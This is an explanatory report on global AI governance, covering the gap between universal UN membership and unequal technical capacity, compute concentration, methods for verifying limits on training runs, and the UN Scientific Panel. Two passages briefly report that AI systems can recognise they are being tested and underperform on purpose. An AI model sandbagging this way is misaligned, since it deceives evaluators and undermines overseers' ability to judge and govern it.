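# Universal membership and unequal technical capacity in global AI governance

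## Membership and technical ability in AI governance

Global AI governance is the set of agreements, institutions and rules through which states try to manage artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Equal membership is easier to arrange than equal technical capacity. In July 2026 the United Nations convened all 193 of its member states in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Far fewer states can build the most advanced AI systems, test them, or find out what other countries are doing with them. It is disputed whether governance with universal membership can work when technical capacity is this unequal.

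Suppose two states join an agreement under which no party may train an AI system above a certain size without telling the others beforehand. Each has one vote on the text and one on how to respond to a breach. A year later, another party declares that it has trained nothing above the limit. One of the two states has satellites, an intelligence service and engineers who know how many chips and how much electricity such a training run takes, so it can check the declaration against its own evidence. The other lacks these resources, so it can accept or reject the declaration but cannot tell whether it is true. If it relies on the first state's findings, it has to trust a government that may have its own reasons for preferring one answer.

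Both states have full participation in governance, meaning they are members with the formal right to speak, draft and vote. They differ in technical capacity, meaning the people, equipment, data and institutions a state needs to build, evaluate, verify or judge AI systems and claims about them. A state can gain participation quickly by signing an agreement, but building capacity takes money and years, and buying access to AI products does not supply it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), by a panel of 40 scientists and experts, makes much the same distinction between having access to AI and having the capacity to influence its development. It counts infrastructure, talent and the competence of public institutions as parts of capacity.

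### Building, evaluating, verifying and judging

Four tasks call on this capacity, and they demand quite different things of a state.

Building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, is by far the most expensive form of technical capacity. It requires compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train AI systems (the stage at which they learn from data) and to run them. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) reported that the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, the American company xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips, cost about $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households. The hardware cost of leading supercomputers had been doubling every year, and on that trend the largest one in 2030 would cost around $200 billion, which few national budgets could cover.

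Evaluation is testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Testers ask the system questions with known answers, give it longer tasks that involve using software tools, or try to make it break its safety rules. This work needs skilled people more than giant data centres, but it also needs access to the system, and governments have limited access. The United Nations panel found that the companies under evaluation largely design the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Some methods examine a system's internal workings, and outsiders can use them on a closed system only if its developer gives them access.

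Verification is checking whether a party to an agreement is doing what it promised. Depending on the agreement, the evidence may come from satellites, chip records or on-site inspectors. Verification is easy to confuse with evaluation because both produce technical findings about AI, but evaluation examines a system rather than a party's conduct. Even a flawless evaluation of a declared system reveals nothing about one that the party trained in secret. And a state might pass verification by reporting every training run as the agreement requires, even if one of the resulting systems is dangerous.

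The remaining task is to judge evidence that others have gathered, such as a test report or an inspector's findings, and decide whether to accept, question or reject it. This task requires the least equipment but still takes expertise, and a state would need that expertise even if another body did all the testing and inspecting. The United Nations panel listed several ways a test result can mislead. A system may have memorised the answers because the test questions were in its training data. The test may be too easy to distinguish a very capable system from a better one. Some systems can recognise that they are being tested, and may then underperform on purpose. An official who does not know about these problems will accept a reassuring score without questioning it.

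In practice, a state can also become a serious evaluator of AI systems without being a leading builder, provided that developers cooperate. Pilz and colleagues found that the United Kingdom, long a supercomputing power, now has only a marginal share of AI supercomputers. Yet after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, it set up one of the two most prominent AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced systems. According to the United Nations panel, however, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. This shortage leaves poor countries with the fewest alternatives.

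Those few states that can build frontier AI, or verify how others build it, are the capable states.

### How unequal the distribution is

On the capacity to build AI, the panel reported that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China held 15%, and the rest of the world held 10%. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 notable AI models that year, compared with 35 in China and 13 in the rest of the world.

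The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The panel reported that a single provider has 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the supply chain. ASML, a European company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia, in the United States, designs the leading chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A government with money and good engineers would still depend on these companies and on the governments with authority over them. Those governments gain leverage over AI development whether or not anyone on their territory trains a frontier model.

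More recent estimates, made with a different method, are similar. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used customs records and data on domestic chip production to estimate where chips went. The October 2026 update of its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The differences from the panel's 75% and 15% are not evidence of a decline, because the panel's numbers cover large clusters that researchers could identify from public reports, while Epoch AI's cover chips that it traced through trade and production. Together, the two methods support a rough ordering, with the United States at nearly three quarters, China a distant second, and all other states together between a tenth and a fifth.

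### Secret, rented and foreign-owned compute

The 75% figure comes from a dataset that Pilz and colleagues compiled from company announcements, existing lists and news searches. They estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025, but believed the shares were broadly representative. That assumption is safer for the United States than for China, where public information is scarcer. Economists at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's cluster data as a lower bound and omit China from their chart of planned clusters.

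Smuggling also makes China's computing power harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that chips equivalent in computing power to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would be roughly a third of China's total compute but only about 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI gives for the whole world. Hidden chips could therefore substantially change an estimate of China's capacity while hardly altering the ranking of countries. The effect on the capacity estimate matters more for verification, because inspectors would want to find uncounted clusters.

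Rented compute is harder to attribute to a country, because a developer in one country can use and benefit from a data centre in another through a cloud service. American export controls generally permit Chinese customers to rent computing power abroad, subject to restrictions on its use and checks against sanctions lists, and Epoch AI leaves such rentals out of its smuggling estimates. Renting does not necessarily indicate weak technical capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent the vast majority of the chips they use from cloud companies.

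Some data centres are in one state but owned or run by another state's companies. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's cluster list is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is to build and to operate in partnership with several American companies. A count by location would credit the campus to the United Arab Emirates, but a count by owner or operator might not, and the choice makes a large difference. By ownership, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to five American companies and just over 5% to all Chinese companies together, excluding smuggled chips and foreign rentals.

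Some countries have so little computing capacity that ownership is hardly an issue. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud chips that sorted countries into a "Compute North" with enough infrastructure to develop AI, a "Compute South" equipped mainly to run finished systems, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

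All of these numbers also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. The numbers also measure the means of building and running AI in general. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI compute does not go to the top frontier developers, so a national total overstates what a country devotes to frontier systems. The total also does not show whether a country's officials could evaluate a model or judge a report, since a state in the compute desert might train thirty good analysts long before it could afford a cluster.

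### Concentration among states and among companies

Saying that "the United States holds 75%" of compute is shorthand, since companies own most of that share. Concentration among companies differs from concentration among states. Dividing the market evenly among twenty American firms would bring other states no closer to having their own capacity. Compute would be distributed far more equally across countries if one firm spread its data centres over fifty of them, but that firm would still make the decisions.

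AI capacity is now highly concentrated in private companies, and among a few of them. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models of 2025, according to the United Nations panel. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

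Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar in Singapore, reviews Matthijs Maas's book on the design of global AI governance in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). He objects to the book's constant appeal to what "we" should do, because the people who could act are not one group. States can regulate markets, control strategic inputs and impose costs on companies, but private firms make many of the choices with the largest consequences: which frontier systems to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release them. Chesterman points to the Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which United Nations members committed themselves to bring their digital legislation into line with international law but only called on technology companies to respect it.

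He does not conclude that states have become powerless, and his examples would not support that conclusion. American controls on chip exports have limited other countries' access to the compute needed for frontier systems. The same examples also show that such power can be unsteady. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted controls on the weights of certain advanced models (the learned numbers that make a model work). The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on advanced chips. By mid-2026 the American government had provided for scrutiny of frontier models before their release, but the scheme was voluntary and the benchmarking process was classified, so other governments would have little basis for judging the results.

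Chesterman's essay rests on cases and does not measure how often firms or governments get their way, but it complicates the opening example. Even the state with the satellites may depend on its own companies to know what they are training, and it can keep its promises to other states only as far as its authority over those companies allows. States also have unequal authority over companies. Washington can restrict the supply of chips to much of the world, while a small state can set conditions for its own market, which a large developer may be able to do without.

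### Four positions and three questions

There are four positions on how to address the gap between votes and technical capacity. One is to include every state from the start, because AI affects all of them and rules written by a few states will lack the consent of the rest. Another is to begin with the states that can verify compliance, since they can check one another's promises, and let others join later. A third is to create a common verifier, an international body that would check compliance for all members, including those that could not do so themselves. The fourth is to put national expertise first. Its supporters argue that a vote is worth little to a government that cannot judge what it is voting on.

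Much of the disagreement is over three questions. The first is whether a state can trust checks that it cannot carry out itself. If it cannot, a common verifier is of little use to most of its members. The second is whether an agreement needs every state, or only those whose defection would defeat its purpose. The third is whether capable states and companies can share capacity at a bearable cost without also spreading dangerous abilities.

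## What it takes to verify an AI agreement, and who can do it

Several proposals for an international AI agreement would ban training any model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations, because the largest training runs have tended to produce the most capable systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four of these proposals, and their thresholds for an outright ban range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

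A party could break the limit by understating a declared run, by carrying out a secret run on chips that inspectors know about, or by using chips they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification along the same lines and adds a check on whether an honestly declared system has the properties that the rules demand. It treats a verification scheme as only about as reliable as its least reliable part, because a party that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. For example, perfect monitoring of every known data centre would achieve little if a government could build another one unnoticed.

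### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Few companies can make AI chips or their essential parts. Koopmanschap and Barten note that, besides the dependence on TSMC and ASML, only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the high-bandwidth memory the chips require. A registry could therefore record each new chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a known data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that make cutting-edge AI chips and estimates that a registry of owners and locations would take less than a year to set up. The work requires record-keepers and auditors rather than AI researchers. But the records belong to the companies that make and own the chips, so a small state would see them only if those companies, or the governments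 with authority over them, agreed to share them.

Chips already in use are harder to account for. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten, who start from this count, think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million chips with no known owner. Even when a chip's owner is known, it may be unclear which building the chip is in. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15% of the chips.

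If chips are missing from the records, states can look for the buildings that house them. One way is to use national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence used to check on other states. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, usually with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers beside it. Such cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

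Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of software that picks out data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. This was one small test on public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more.

Electricity records are also less useful for detecting smaller data centres. A steady load of 10 megawatts is obvious to the company that supplies it, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce much the same pattern. The state under suspicion can also refuse to hand over its utilities' records, just as it can refuse to let surveillance aircraft into its airspace, whereas satellites can observe it without permission.

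Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that foreign analysts could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100 chips if nobody tried to hide them. If someone did, they think nobody could rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that searching for secret data centres would work, and recommend tracking chips from the factory instead. Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. The three papers are not independent, however. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, including the other two papers, and found that most of the measures were slight variants of the same ideas.

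The search is likely to become harder. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so the limit has to fall and smaller sites begin to matter. Advances in distributed training, which splits one run across several locations, would let a government use many small sites instead of one large one. One response is to restrict not only compute but also research on better algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with such a restriction, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but some are not ready for use.

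### Checking what known chips are doing

Inspectors who enter a declared data centre can compare the chips with the registry and install cameras to check that nobody moves them. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such counts would take less than a year to prepare. A count does not reveal what the chips are computing, though. Training a model and serving a finished one to users use the same basic arithmetic, so a chip doing one looks much like a chip doing the other.

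Scher and Thiergart therefore describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. The operator declares what it used them for, and inspectors verify as many of the declarations as they can. If they verify 90% of the chip-hours, the operator has to show that the remaining 720,000 are too few for a forbidden run. The accounting is less exact in practice, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. An operator may declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and the extra 0.5 × 10²⁵ could be repetition or a second, secret run.

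Inspectors can verify a declaration about a training run by repeating part of the run. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the code, data and settings. Inspectors choose some of the intervals at random, rerun them on other computers and check whether they get the same result. This takes far less computing than the original run, but inspectors need the model's weights and code, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. They also need a computing facility that both sides trust not to leak them. An operator might also fabricate records of training that never took place, so inspectors would need further tests to detect forgeries.

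Monitoring devices attached to the hardware could show whether any undeclared work took place. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) sets out a design for one that monitors the cables connecting a data centre to the outside world. The device reads all the data going in and out and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint from which nobody can reconstruct the original. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the data. Later the inspectors pick some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has altered the data, the hash will no longer match.

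Inspectors can keep this manageable by checking a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks will catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If an operator has falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks give inspectors a 96% chance of finding a false one, however many records there are.

The design is meant for the traffic of a model serving customers. It does not directly prevent a secret training run, but it makes the results hard to send out through the monitored cables. Inspectors would need taps on the connections between chips to see the training itself. Baker and colleagues think the most thorough version would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary networking hardware.

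Power meters are simpler to install than taps but easier to fool. Training and serving draw power in different patterns, but Scher and Thiergart expect that an operator could disguise one as the other by making it perhaps 20% slower, which a government could easily tolerate. They suggest letting an inspector read the code once while recording the power draw of approved work. Later readings that departed from this baseline would justify inspecting the code again.

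Scher and Thiergart also favour a method that makes a large training run impractical instead of trying to detect one. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, which requires very fast connections. Serving a finished model requires much less communication, because a small group of chips can produce text on its own. An operator could divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would check the cables and cameras without seeing any code. The restriction would hinder some permitted work, such as generating video, and would become ineffective if developers learned to train large models over slow connections.

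Security features built into the chips would in principle reveal the most. A chip could sign a certificate stating which code and data it had used, or refuse to run without a licence. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have all introduced or announced some of the necessary features. Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a government's attempts to break them, noting that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high security certification. Manufacturers generally cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have to trust an American company's features, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's.

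### Asking the people involved

Staff can provide evidence of a violation, in addition to the evidence from chips and cables. The papers on two earlier models list 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and Baker and colleagues argue that a secret shared among so many people is hard to keep. Inspectors could interview staff using a short list of agreed questions. A whistleblower programme could offer secure reporting channels, rewards and asylum. These methods need no new technology, and they apply to both hidden and declared data centres. Staff may also know about attempts to tamper with the other checks.

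It is uncertain how well interviews and other methods that rely on insiders would work. A government could restrict a forbidden training run to a small, closely watched team, and the number of people needed may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering. Interviews also depend on the host government letting its citizens speak freely to foreigners. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept communications without the host's consent, but few states have agencies that could do this inside a leading AI company.

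### Physical access and unfinished technology

Scher and Thiergart found that most of the approaches they reviewed were years from use, but that physical access can often replace technology that is not ready. Chips that securely report their own location might take two to four years to develop, but inspectors could visit data centres and count chips almost at once. Inspectors could also read an operator's code themselves instead of relying on secure hardware to check the code without revealing it. In an emergency, inspectors could confirm that a data centre had disconnected its power supply.

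This substitution makes verification easier technically but harder politically, because the operator has to reveal more of its secrets and the host government has to admit more foreigners to sensitive sites. The effect on states with little technical capacity depends on the task. Many governments could train people to count chips, but few have staff who could read the code of a frontier training run and notice what was wrong with it.

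Baker and colleagues reach a similar view of what is ready. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle provide evidence of compliance by itself:

- security features inside chips
- network taps
- sensors for power and other physical measurements
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

States could use the last three with relatively little preparation. The three technical layers could probably be circumvented until research on them had progressed substantially. These judgements are based on a literature review, original analysis and 18 interviews with experts in fields such as hardware security and international relations. The interviews served to find errors and answer narrow technical questions, so they are not a survey of expert opinion on readiness. The report is a working paper published before formal peer review.

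The technical layers had reached the stage of designs and small pilots by 2026. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus comparatively cheap parts. Their paper specifies the device but does not report building one. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) combines network taps with re-running. Each side would repeat the declared work on its own computers and the two would compare results, so neither would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and invites specialists to correct it. A version posted online as *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* acknowledges that secret data centres would defeat the system and leaves that problem to be solved politically.

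The hardware firm Amodo is creating a pilot that uses network taps and re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its own account in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot is unfinished, and a working system would have to cover far more than a rack, including data centres of 100,000 chips or more. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists open engineering questions, such as whether an optical signal remains strong enough after a tap has split it and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps in time.

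The table lists the methods. Lead times in years are Scher and Thiergart's estimates from November 2024 and assume that someone does the necessary work.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it needs | Readiness | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Chips that go missing after manufacture | Factory reports, serial numbers, auditors | Under 1 year; gaps for older chips | Chip makers, chip owners and their governments |
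| Satellite images | Large undeclared sites | Images and trained analysts; no consent | Usable now; unreliable below about 10 megawatts | States with satellites, sellers of images |
| Electricity records | Large, steady power use | Utility data | Usable now; cannot single out AI | Host state and its utilities |
| Data-centre inspections | Missing, moved or extra chips | Inspectors, cameras, entry to the site | Under 1 year | Host state and operator |
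| Network taps | Data that does not match declared work | Taps, stored data, a secure checking facility | Designs and a small pilot | Operator, host state, a few research teams |
| Power sensors | Unexplained computing | Sensors and one look at the code | Under 2 years | Operator and host state |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Attempts to join chips into one large run | Network equipment and cameras; no code | Under 1 year | Operator and host state |
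| Security features in chips | Code and data that a chip uses | Chips that both sides trust | Early versions exist; probably breakable | Chip designers |
| Re-running samples | False accounts of training | Weights, code, data, trusted computers | 1–5 years | Developer; states with suitable chips |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Violations that staff know about | Interviewers, safe channels, legal protection | Under 1 year; effectiveness uncertain | Host state; states that offer asylum |
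| National intelligence | Potentially any violation | Agencies with sources and technical reach | In use; effectiveness uncertain | A few powerful states |
| Evaluation of the finished model | Abilities out of line with the declaration | Skilled testers and access to the model | In use; weak evidence about training size | Developers and evaluation institutes |

The host state or the operator has some control over most of these methods. Even a state with excellent engineers could not use them without permission, so an agreement would have to settle access rights as well as technical standards. Satellites and intelligence are the main exceptions, and they favour states that are already powerful.

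### Testing the finished model

Evaluating a model gives only indirect evidence of whether its developer kept to a limit on training operations. If the model is much more capable than others trained with the declared number of operations, testers have reason to investigate, but the developer may have found a better algorithm. A poor score is also weak evidence of compliance, because the developer may have made the model underperform or the testers may have failed to bring out its full ability.

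Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this with older arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could distinguish two missiles that looked identical by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and any trained expert could confirm the reading. No comparable measurement exists for how dangerous an AI model is. By this standard, a limit on operations is easier to verify than a limit on dangerous abilities, even if the limit on abilities is closer to what governments care about.

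Scher and Thiergart name three conditions for an evaluation that another country could rely on. The testers must have the right model, since a developer could submit a weaker one than it uses. The developer must be able to keep the model's weights secret, and the testers must be able to do the same with their questions. And the test must measure what it claims to measure. They regard the first two as largely solved in theory, though existing chips may not be secure enough for the solutions to work against a hostile state. The third depends on progress in the science of evaluation.

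The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has taken part in a pilot that addresses the second condition, working with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety evaluations using confidential computing, a hardware feature that keeps data encrypted except inside an approved program. In the general method, the developer and the testers both inspect the program in advance. The developer then supplies its model, the testers supply their questions, and the program releases only the agreed result. An article in Lawfare argues that the United States and China could use the same approach to check each other's compliance without giving away secrets, because they could inspect every line of the program, whereas a human inspector would remember what he had seen. The pilot took place between a company and a government on good terms, so it did not test whether the method would work against a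 party that wanted to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current versions of the hardware.

The British institute can test frontier models without building them. But when a developer keeps its model private, the developer decides whether outside testers may see the model's internal workings, switch off its safeguards or test it before release.

More countries evaluate AI models than develop frontier ones. In November 2024 Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched an international network of AI safety institutes. China was not a founding member. In their first joint exercise, institutes from the network tested Meta's Llama 3.1. Access was not a problem because the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it without the developer's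 continuing consent. The institutes have no guarantee that they could work together on a private model, and few of the network's members could carry out the other checks in the table.

### One declaration, three states

Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 10²⁶ operations, and an operator in one member state declares a run of 6 × 10²⁵. Three other members want to know whether the declaration is true. The first has frontier laboratories and a large intelligence service, the second has an evaluation institute but no frontier laboratory, and the third has neither.

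The state with frontier laboratories can begin without asking anyone. Its analysts estimate the number of chips from satellite images of the site's cooling and power equipment, then multiply by the top speed of each chip and the length of the run. If the site could have done at most 8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, the run did not break the limit there. If the maximum is 3 × 10²⁶, the declaration may still be true, but the state would need access to confirm it. With access, its engineers could re-run samples of the training on their own chips and judge whether the amount of repeated calculation looked normal. The operator would have good reason to hesitate to let them in, because companies from their country compete with it. Even with access, they could not rule out that the operator had continued the run at a hidden site.

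The state with only an evaluation institute could test the finished model, if the operator allowed it, and compare the results with those of models whose training is better known. It might find that the model was surprisingly capable and demand an explanation, but it could not work out from the results how many operations the training had used. Its specialists could read another state's report on the re-run samples and ask who chose the samples, how many there were, and whether the declared run had produced the model that the institute tested. They could also buy satellite images. They could repeat the training themselves only if somebody lent them suitable chips and the operator released its code.

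The third state can confirm that the operator submitted a declaration and that the declared number is below the limit. It can look up the site in public sources such as Epoch AI's catalogue. If the agreement gives every member the right to appoint inspectors, it can send someone to help count chips, and it can offer asylum to a whistleblower. It cannot determine whether the run stayed under the limit, or whether another government's finding about the run is sound. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a state might rely on the rivalry between stronger ones. It could expect the United States and China to watch each other closely, since each has an interest in catching violations by the other.

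If the data centre is on the third state's territory, the others may still need that state's cooperation, because its utility holds the electricity records and its government decides whether inspectors may enter. The third state could then allow or block an inspection even though it had no means of judging the results.

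## The case for including every state from the start

Supporters of universal membership want every state to take part while governments are still writing the rules, including states that could not check any foreign data centres. António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, made this case when he opened the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he called AI an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent" and said that most nations had had no say in decisions that would shape their futures.

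The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, said in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that talks on AI governance are legitimate only if the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America) can take part substantively and has an equal voice. It also asked for developing countries to have a role in setting standards and evaluation methods. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, had called for "full inclusion" a year earlier, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

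Supporters of including every state from the start argue that a state should not have to acquire technical capacity before it gets a say. None of them claims that a seat is enough. Egriselda López of El Salvador, who co-chaired the Dialogue with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, told delegates that effective participation also takes skills, infrastructure, money and institutions. Three arguments support including every state from the start, and some depend more on facts than others.

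### A say for those affected

People should have a part in decisions that affect their lives, and few would dispute that AI systems built in a few countries affect people in nearly every country. The first claim is a principle about who should decide, so evidence about technical capacity cannot refute it. A government that cannot estimate the size of a training run still has to deal with the consequences if the resulting system puts its citizens out of work or helps criminals defraud them.

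The principle does not settle how much say each state should have. If influence should match exposure, a heavily affected state could claim more than one vote. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, claimed in *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say, but it gave no measure of exposure.

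There is also a gap between people and the governments that speak for them. Chagas (2026) points out in *After Geneva, AI Governance Must Confront the Trust Deficit* that the Dialogue reaches organisations able to take part in multilateral processes, but does not naturally reach Brazil's quilombola communities, which descend from people who escaped slavery. Some quilombolas associate AI with surveillance, but a seat for Brazil gives their communities an indirect voice at best.

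### Rules written by a few

The argument about who drafts the rules consists of two predictions: that the states drafting them will suit themselves, and that the states left out will later reject them. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that the agenda depends on who takes part. The organisers of the Geneva meeting received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, the ITU reported, while most other groups put safety first. Technically capable states need capacity-building less, so a drafting group made up only of those states might give it little attention. The evidence is indirect, however, because it compares governments with groups such as companies and academics, not rich governments with poor ones.

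The prediction that excluded states will reject the rules is harder to test because no binding global rules on frontier AI exist yet.

### Joining late

Supporters also argue that latecomers seldom change rules that others have set. The United Nations itself is a useful case. Tammsaar hoped the Dialogue would lead to a "San Francisco moment" for AI, an allusion to the 1945 conference that drafted the UN Charter. About 50 states took part, and the Charter gave five of them permanent seats and vetoes on the Security Council. Most of today's 193 members joined later. They obtained four more non-permanent seats in the 1960s, but the permanent five kept their privileges. In August 2025 Japan, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and India, complained that the latest round of talks on reforming the Council had produced no substantial outcome.

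The UN Charter is unusually hard to change because any amendment needs the consent of all five permanent members. A group of technically capable states could write easier amendment rules into an AI agreement, or promise newcomers full votes from the day they join. The danger for latecomers therefore depends partly on which rules the founders choose.

Rules can also spread without a treaty. Companies that redesign a product to satisfy the European Union's AI Act may sell the same version elsewhere, leaving other countries with standards they did not help write. Guterres also argued for acting quickly because the concentration of computing power, data and talent becomes harder to undo with time. That may well be true, but a seat at the Dialogue would not by itself slow the concentration.

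### Where the count of 118 states comes from

All three arguments assume that most states have so far had little part in AI governance. The usual evidence comes from *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of an advisory body to the United Nations Secretary-General. The advisory body sampled seven prominent AI initiatives outside the United Nations and found that seven countries were parties to all of them, while 118, mostly in the Global South, were parties to none.

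In *Unlocking AI's potential for all*, the body's co-chairs, Artigas and Manyika, accurately described the count as covering a sample of major efforts outside the United Nations. Others have dropped this qualification. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) describes the 118 countries as not party to "any significant" international initiative. By July 2026, the number had also appeared in the UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report. Chagas notes that the Panel took it from the UN's trade and development agency and described the countries as not engaged in major AI governance discussions.

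That description goes beyond what the advisory body measured. Its count excluded UN initiatives, in which these countries do have seats. UNESCO's member states, for example, had all adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. The count also measures formal membership in 2024 rather than influence, and it predates the Geneva Dialogue. It is good evidence that the best-known initiatives outside the United Nations had left out most of the world, but not that 118 governments were absent from every serious discussion of AI.

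Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise describes many frameworks with few steady participants. He draws on the same UN report, so his account is not independent confirmation. He adds from his own analysis that governments still make the decisive choices in AI diplomacy, even at meetings that include companies and civil society. If he is right, a state without a seat loses a part in those choices as well as the chance to comment.

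### Resolution 79/325 and the Scientific Panel

The UN General Assembly has created two bodies intended to serve every member state. Their legal basis is resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may be a UN employee. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs.

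Newsday quoted Guterres as saying that the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. The Panel gives every government the same evidence at the same time, which helps officials who have to judge other people's claims about AI. But it summarises existing research and does not test models or inspect data centres, and its reports have to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Brookings reported that the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. Without recommendations, governments that lack their own specialists are less able than others to work out what to do with the reports.

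States were less united about appointing the members. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 names, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* lists only the United States and Paraguay as voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated. The other 72 member states cast no recorded vote.

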